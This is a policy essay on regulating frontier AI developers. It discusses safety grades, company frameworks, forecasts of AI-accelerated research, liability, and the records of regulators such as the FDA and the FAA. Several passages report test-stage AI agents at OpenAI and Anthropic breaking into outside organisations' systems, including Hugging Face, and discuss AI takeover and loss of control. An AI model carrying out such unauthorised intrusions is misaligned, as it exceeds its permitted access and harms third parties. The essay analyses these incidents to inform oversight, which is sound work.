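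The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known attempt to grade the companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
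| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The institute relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what the companies say, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The evidence ends on 3 June, before the agent incidents became public. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates only how companies manage risk, came to a similar view in July 2025, with scores of 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 20% for Google DeepMind.

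### What voluntary practice has achieved

AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to, and legislators later copied the idea. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Anthropic says its framework led it to develop better classifiers against biological weapons, and some other companies now use similar ones.

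The frameworks have also affected decisions about models. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might be its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and it applied its strictest security rules while it investigated. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. OpenAI identified the danger and acted on it, but it also judged for itself whether its response was sufficient.

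Much of the evidence against the AI companies comes from their own disclosures. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that it could have kept quiet about, since the victims it reached had not detected them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a day before the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, describes how it had paused internal access to another model after failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face incident and publish their own report. A company that disclosed nothing would look better by comparison, which is a good reason not to leave disclosure up to each company.

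### Disclosure, audit or a regulator?

The case for mandatory disclosure is strong. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so one company's report can help the others. A legal duty would also apply to less open companies, provided it covered unauthorised access to other organisations' systems even when nobody is hurt. But a company can only report what it knows, so disclosure would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in early July, when the people in charge did not yet understand what was happening.

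Outside auditors could have asked whether OpenAI's monitoring covered its most dangerous tests and whether Anthropic's test environments were really offline. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI suggest that outsiders with good access can discover problems a company has missed. But they had that access because OpenAI agreed to it, and a less confident company could refuse. This supports compulsory audits, with the auditor's access set by law.

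An audit against a company's own framework would not prevent the company from weakening that framework. California's law penalises breaches but lets a developer revise its framework. Companies can also keep their legal obligations separate from their broader promises, which may leave the more ambitious promises unenforceable. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address Californian and European law, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

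Fixing this requires a public body that can set minimum standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government set them and examine whether each company's framework meets them. The best argument for this comes from Anthropic, which says it cannot provide the strongest safeguards alone and that competition and weak regulation contributed to its retreat. A common rule would put careful companies at less of a disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. OpenAI has also lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, though a company that helps write the rules may get ones that suit it.

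A regulator would face some of the same difficulties as the companies. If Anthropic's scientists cannot tell whether a model has passed a threshold, government scientists may not be able to either, and a rule fixed in 2023 would have become outdated. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are also a reason not to rely on a licence for release, since they happened during testing.

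## What does the case from long-term risk add?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI could change its procedures afterwards. The case from long-term risk is about failures that would leave no chance to do that. AI capabilities grow quickly, developers cannot reliably predict which ones a new model will have, and some of the resulting failures could be impossible to undo. Societies usually make a technology safe by trial and error. For example, investigators study a plane crash, and regulators change the rules for the next plane. This works only if people survive the error and can still correct its cause. If they might not, oversight has to be in place before the harm occurs.

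Failures can be irreversible in different ways. Once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are on the internet, nobody can recall them. If someone engineered a pandemic with a model's help, the deaths would be irreversible. The survivors could still learn from it, so the argument in this case is that too many people would die before they did. Only a disaster such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would rule out learning, and there is less direct evidence for these dangers than for the others.

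### The 2023 statement

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models as those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They included models that only might be dangerous because they wanted rules that would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was.

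They thought that three problems set these models apart from other software:

- Unexpected capabilities. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computation, but specific skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared suddenly. (The authors acknowledge that other researchers dispute this.) Users also discover abilities after release. They found, for example, that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step.
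- Deployment safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same ability can also be useful or harmful depending on circumstances that the developer cannot see.
- Proliferation. Running a model costs far less than creating it, so many more people can misuse one than could build one. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application, and within a week users had posted them publicly. Thieves could also take a model before its release.

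If this is right, rules for hospitals or banks cannot be enough, because the danger may come from users whom no sector regulator oversees, or arise before the developer has released anything. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed three building blocks for regulation that would start during development. First, experts from inside and outside the industry would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Second, regulators would learn about the companies' work through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Third, there would be a way to ensure compliance, which could be anything from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

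The authors thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. But they noted that a licence for release might come too late, since a company could use a model internally or have it stolen before releasing it. They therefore also considered licences for development, which they compared to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States.

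Lawmakers have since adopted many of the proposed visibility measures but few of the other proposals. California's law requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the example in the 2023 paper. Illinois also requires audits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging consensus that Congress should build on. However, the states have mostly let companies decide the content of safety standards, and none requires developers to show that a model is safe in order to get a licence.

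### What has changed since 2023

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Some models now come much closer, according to their developers' assessments. Anthropic can no longer call the biological risk from its models low, and OpenAI has given Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking. The evidence is stronger for hacking, because agents have broken into real companies. Nobody can run the decisive experiment for biological weapons, which would be to let an amateur try to make one.

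The newest evidence concerns AI systems that do AI research. If these systems help build models that are better at AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Dangerous capabilities might then appear faster than companies or governments could prepare for them.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are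 included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than deciding what to research.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

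Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K* matter equally, the rate at which researchers find improvements is proportional to √(*L* × *K*). Tripling that rate with the same *K* takes nine times as much labour. Cotra first estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. Because researchers find the easiest improvements first, she raises her estimate to about ten, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

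OpenAI's measurements show that the automation is uneven. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

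The trend is also becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. For models from 2024 and 2025, this length doubled about every 3.5 months, growing roughly tenfold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

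### Is the risk still long-term?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in 2025, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. On 10 November 2026, the group moved its forecasts much earlier, largely in response to METR's study. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

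If progress continues at its recent rate, even with no further speedup from automation, the group's estimate for the superhuman researcher is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending the speedups that staff report gives an estimate of mid-2028. The group's own model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gives a median of February 2027, or a later date if the group also assumes that AI's contribution was still small in May. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

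Its forecasts have also changed a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In April they made their forecasts for automated coding earlier, and Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little since then and that they were slightly more confident. Less than three months later, they had to explain a speedup that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

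Other people who take the risk seriously are less sure about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive that year. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also points out that a plan that depends on everything happening in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes it won't.

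The label "long-term risk" has always been somewhat misleading, since the argument depends on the harm being unprecedented and irreversible, not distant. Forecasts that the danger could arrive as soon as next year make it harder to dismiss it as a problem for later governments, or to claim that lawmakers have to choose between today's public and a future one.

But shorter forecasts also weaken the case for a new agency, because agencies take a long time to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a regulator that Congress created in 2027 would still be hiring when it was most needed. A new regulator is most useful if the danger is several years away, or if the first powerful systems are manageable and later ones are more dangerous. To handle a danger in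 2027, governments would have to rely largely on existing bodies, such as CAISI, or on emergency powers.

### What the people most worried about catastrophe want

Some of them want a regulator that issues licences. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called for one in remarks that Anderljung and colleagues quote. He wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and ability, and to require security guarantees before deployment.

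OpenAI wants something weaker. Its June blueprint would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards, not block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. These limits are hard to reconcile with the blueprint's statement that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI development. A government that decides the pace needs a way to stop a company that goes faster.

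Others focus on the pace of AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for using domestic regulation to control the pace of American frontier development, and the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, contains powers of this kind. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

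By November, Lifland and colleagues also preferred an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the most uncompromising. They call for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they expect superintelligence to be equally fatal whichever country builds it. In their view, a national regulator that did its job perfectly would still be too weak, because it could not stop a developer abroad.

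These people disagree mainly about whether anybody knows how to make such systems safe. A licence makes sense if there is a standard a careful company could meet. If there isn't, the regulator either approves models without good grounds or refuses them all, which amounts to halting development in one country. They also disagree about foreign rivals. Someone who expects Chinese companies to catch up quickly will see less value in slowing American ones, unless China slows too. But the proposals overlap in practice, since an international agreement would need national bodies to inspect companies and enforce its terms.

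### Rules against unproven dangers

The main objection to the long-term-risk case is that rules based on unproven dangers are arbitrary and have harmful side effects. Nobody can say in advance which models will be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues concede that there was no rigorous method for this, which makes any threshold partly a guess. They also warn that regulators might keep expanding the list of dangerous capabilities. The rules can slow research, including some on safety, and favor large companies that can afford to comply. A government could also abuse its power over AI. The rules may be hard to reverse, because agencies and the companies that have adapted to the rules tend to resist change.

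One reply is that waiting to regulate costs more when the harm can't be reversed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 1% chance of being real and that a rule costing $1 billion would prevent it. If the first failure would cause $10 billion in damage and society could then adopt the rule, the expected cost of waiting is 1% of $11 billion, or $110 million, which is much less than the cost of regulating now. But if the first failure would cost $1 trillion and leave no chance to correct the mistake, the expected cost of waiting is $10 billion, ten times the cost of the rule. Lawsuits would do little to change this, since no company could pay for such a loss. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models whose potential harms were too serious for remedies after the fact.

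The problem with this reply is that if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any rule, including one that does little good. Any argument for a rule therefore needs evidence that the danger is plausible and that the rule would reduce it. There is now good evidence of the danger from hacking. The case that AI could take over depends more on extrapolating from current systems, and it is much less clear which rules would help.

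Society can also learn from smaller failures before a catastrophe. The agent incidents of 2026 were small failures of a kind that could become serious with more capable systems, and they led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their practices. More such warnings may come, though nobody can count on them. Governments can learn from them only if they hear about them, which is a reason to start gathering information early.

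Gathering information costs less than licensing, doesn't commit a government to further regulation, and could show that some fears are exaggerated. METR's work at Anthropic is an example of what governments currently miss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR had extensive access, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers. That is a fair reason not to publish it, but not a reason to keep it from a regulator that can protect secrets. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

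The public and private accounts also differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

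A government with the full evidence might still not know what to do, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of it. Timing would also be a problem, because if a company's progress has doubled in speed, a quarterly report covers what used to be six months of progress. A regulator would need the power to ask questions between reports and to order a company to stop while it waited for the answers.

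## Would a new agency do better than courts and existing regulators?

A new agency is worth creating only if courts and existing regulators can't do the job. People injured by AI can already sue, and the prospect of paying damages may make a company careful before anyone is hurt. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the classic account of when this works in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

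### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p* of an accident that causes harm *h*. Society wants to minimize the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, *x* + *p* × *h*. The company wants to minimize what it expects to pay, which Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives as *x* + *p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the probability that victims sue and *y* is the value of the company's assets. The formula uses the smaller of *h* and *y* because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If victims always sue and the company can cover the whole loss, the two totals are equal and the company takes as much care as society wants, but otherwise it takes too little.

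If a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, the expected harm is $5 billion. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million even if victims are certain to sue. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would leave society $4 billion better off on average, but the company would not buy it. If victims sued only half the time, the company would spend no more than $50 million on precautions. Even if they were certain to sue, the company would need at least $100 billion to lose for the $1 billion precaution to pay for itself.

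Some frontier developers have that much, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth far more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that for firms with considerable assets, inability to pay matters mainly in large catastrophes. This is a fair objection to using the example against lawsuits over chatbots, whose makers can mostly afford the damages. The objection is weak for the disasters in the long-term-risk case, because a developer's value consists largely of profits that investors expect in future, and that value would collapse in the same disaster that produced the claims.

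One remedy is to make companies buy insurance. The insurer charges for the expected harm every year, so the company pays for the risk before an accident happens. In the example, full cover would cost at least $5 billion, which would make the $1 billion precaution worth taking. The law has to require the insurance, because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the rules for American nuclear power. Only developers would be liable for catastrophes, without proof of negligence, and their total liability would be capped. But the nuclear industry's insurance pool holds only about $16 billion, roughly 3% of the loss in the example. Insurers also have to see how careful a company is to charge it the right price, and frontier AI has produced few disasters for them to learn from.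 Trout expects insurers to lobby for stricter regulation and does not consider insurance a substitute for it.

Companies may also escape lawsuits. Shavell's examples are harms that are spread over many people or hard to trace to their source. Someone who made a weapon with the help of an open model might leave no evidence of which model they used. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which had an obvious victim, had no known culprit until OpenAI came forward.

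Companies usually understand their own risks better than officials do, which favours lawsuits over regulation. A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Lawsuits avoid this because each company can decide how much care its own risks justify. But Shavell also considers the case where the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't. Rules can then correct companies that underestimate it. Governments have classified intelligence about hackers and weapons, though METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a developer knows far more than any official about how fast its own research is moving.

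A regulator needs a budget every year, whereas lawsuits cost money only after somebody is hurt. Those lawsuits are expensive, however. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. The cost comparison matters less for frontier AI than for most industries, because a regulator would oversee only a handful of developers.

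Another objection to relying on courts is that their decisions are hard to predict. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that if courts make mistakes, careful companies also risk losing lawsuits, and some will give up useful work as a result. Their solution is to set safety standards in advance and reduce the damages for companies that comply, sometimes to zero. AI companies would welcome such protection, so the standard would have to be demanding enough to justify it.

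Shavell's model generally favours using both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if there were no lawsuits, and the threat of damages pushes the riskier companies above it. Liability adds nothing only when companies are very unlikely to pay for the harm they cause. For most injuries from chatbots, lawsuits can therefore provide much of the incentive to take precautions, and an agency that replaced them might make things worse. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, nearly all of that incentive has to come from regulation.

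### What existing agencies can reach

Many American agencies already deal with AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain it, the highway safety agency can order recalls of self-driving cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination by hiring software. Each becomes involved when somebody uses AI in the products or decisions it oversees. None is responsible for a general-purpose model while a company is training or testing it.

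The FTC has the widest reach, because it can act against unfair or deceptive conduct in almost any business. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. In July 2026 the commission proposed applying this test to companies that secretly steer their models' answers. A model's ordinary mistakes would not break the law, but overstating its accuracy could, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy*.

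The FTC can punish a company that lies about its safety more easily than one that is open about being careless. It is nevertheless trying to use this power on the agent incidents. On 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, in requests of more than 50 pages each. It also plans to make executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). But the investigation is about consumer protection, and it is not clear that Hugging Face was a consumer of OpenAI's unreleased research model.

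The commission's priorities also shift. In July 2025 the White House told it to review investigations and orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. *FTC oversight hearing* (2026) reports that the commission disclaimed any role as a "general AI regulator" at a Senate hearing in 2026. A few months later, with no change in its powers, it was demanding safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic.

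State attorneys general went further in their October suits against OpenAI. Arizona accuses the company of deceiving consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting hacks. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the states want penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adds specific safeguards. The states filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases.

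Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked in September for a temporary order to stop the company from developing new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would allow development only with independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. If a judge granted it, the court would in effect become a licensing authority, deciding which guardrails were good enough with no technical staff and only the evidence the two sides chose to present. Its order would bind only OpenAI, even if a rival was doing the same thing.

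The federal government has improvised too. In June, export controls forced Fable 5 off the market, though they formally barred only foreign nationals from using it. Bullock objects that officials used powers designed for something else and gave Anthropic no due process. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. A later White House could drop this mandate much more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

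The gap left by courts and existing regulators is mostly in overseeing what companies do internally before anyone is injured. No federal agency has a standing duty to check whether a developer's test environments are secure, whether it protects its models from theft, or how it uses its most capable models internally. Investigators can ask about these things after an incident if they find a connection to consumers. An existing agency could fill the gap if Congress gave it the authority and staff, so the case for a new one depends on whether any existing agency is well suited to the work.

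### The records of other regulators

The FDA's best-known success was keeping thalidomide off the US market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it in the early 1960s because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The agency counts 17 affected children in the United States, where doctors had received samples.

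Delays in approving drugs also kill people, although the victims are harder to identify. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that the agency approved in this period and companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Approval doesn't guarantee that a drug is safe, either. A team led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

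The useful lesson for AI is that much of the delay in drug approvals came from a shortage of reviewers. But an AI regulator could not get the kind of evidence that drug regulators rely on. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, and a trial can count how many patients it helps and harms. A frontier model has thousands of uses, its developer keeps changing it, and no trial can measure how often it would contribute to a catastrophe. Drug trials also take place under supervision before the drug reaches the public, whereas an AI model can harm outsiders during its tests.

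No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial nuclear reactor, despite the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But reactors have become extremely expensive to build. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, its first such approval since 1978. They opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Regulation was only part of the reason. Builders also started before the design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

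Caution about nuclear power can do harm if people burn coal instead. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity worldwide, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A regulator that considers only reactor accidents will miss the deaths from coal. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it ignored the medical research or software repairs lost by delaying a model.

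Engineers know how a reactor melts down and can calculate how likely a pump is to fail, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a frontier model might escape control. Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a model can also be stolen by copying its weights. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence of the burdens strict licensing can impose than of the safety it would bring to AI.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do them all. Boeing's 737 MAX had a new system that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about how the system worked when the group was deciding what training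 pilots would need. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

The U.S. House committee that investigated the crashes also blamed the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis suggested the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency left the plane in service while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months later.

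This record is the most relevant, since a government short of AI experts would also be tempted to let companies check themselves. But the FAA could have found the MAX's fault with ordinary engineering methods had it known the facts, while tests of AI models are often inconclusive. The FAA's wider record is also much better. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed everyone aboard. That was largely because investigators had explained so many earlier crashes, and AI has no such history of accidents to learn from.

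The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for about 3,300 American brokerage firms, examines them and disciplines their staff. The firms fund it through fees, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. This arrangement lets FINRA hire without federal pay limits, which is one reason some people have proposed a similar body for AI.

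Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records that FINRA publishes on financial advisers. In 2019 they reported that 7% had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found another one in the industry within a year. FINRA had made the misconduct public without keeping the offenders out. (The figures can't show how much worse advisers would have behaved without FINRA.)

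A private regulator for frontier AI would differ from FINRA mainly in its membership. FINRA has 3,300 members and no single firm dominates it, whereas a body for frontier developers might have five members, each paying a large part of the budget. FINRA also gets steady evidence from the complaints of cheated investors, who can count their losses. The SEC, which has thousands of employees, oversees FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, so a private AI regulator would probably need a capable public one above it.

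### Staff, tests and capture

CAISI, the existing American candidate for the job, is struggling. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it lost its director in July after he had spent three months in the post, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the center, which it describes as "tiny", still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

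Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, while Britain's institute started with £100 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has close to $1 billion a year to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors and other users of nuclear material. A draft House bill that Bullock analyses would give CAISI $100 million a year and make it a regulator outside NIST. In June the House science committee advanced a separate bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

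Even a well-funded regulator could struggle to hire leading AI researchers, because ordinary federal salaries stop at just under $200,000 a year and these researchers can earn several times as much elsewhere. In 2021 fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went into government, according to Stanford's AI Index. Congress could exempt a regulator from the pay limits, as it has done for some financial agencies. Some researchers would also accept less money for interesting work and access to every company's models, though they might leave if the agency stopped publishing or kept losing its directors.

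Even a well-paid staff would need tests that work. In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology finds no agreed method for measuring loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI. There is no agreed test even for the ability to help with hacking or weapons. Definitions also take time, and Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Until the tests exist, a mandatory check before release will either delay models or let them through untested.

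The legal scholar Neel Guha and colleagues made a broader case for caution in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They found that supporters of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing often ignored whether these measures were technically and institutionally feasible. Licensing requires a test that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and auditing requires a standard to audit against. They also found that proposals often did not match the harm they were meant to prevent, and that reforms unrelated to AI would sometimes work better. This is a strong argument against licensing every capable model now, but a weaker one against an agency that begins by collecting information and inspecting security, tasks for which officials can borrow methods from other fields.

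The shortage of expertise makes regulatory capture more likely, where the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, officials who depend on companies for data, test methods and future jobs may start to see problems as the companies do. Khan points out that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. Public consultation offers some protection because it lets others see and contest a change. She adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

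Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for RAND's *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies shaping which issues get onto the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasizes the wrong goals. Critics of AI regulation often fear instead that large companies will obtain burdensome rules to keep out small ones.

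These opinions come from a small group and don't show how often the companies succeed. But they suggest that refusing to create a regulator does not protect against capture, since an industry that wants no rules can capture Congress instead. The study's recommendations include building technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and stricter ethics and transparency rules. Most of these would cost little compared with the regulator itself.

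### Would the agency be independent of the president?

For 90 years, Congress could protect a regulator from political pressure by putting a commission in charge and forbidding the president to fire its members without good cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed the protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will too.

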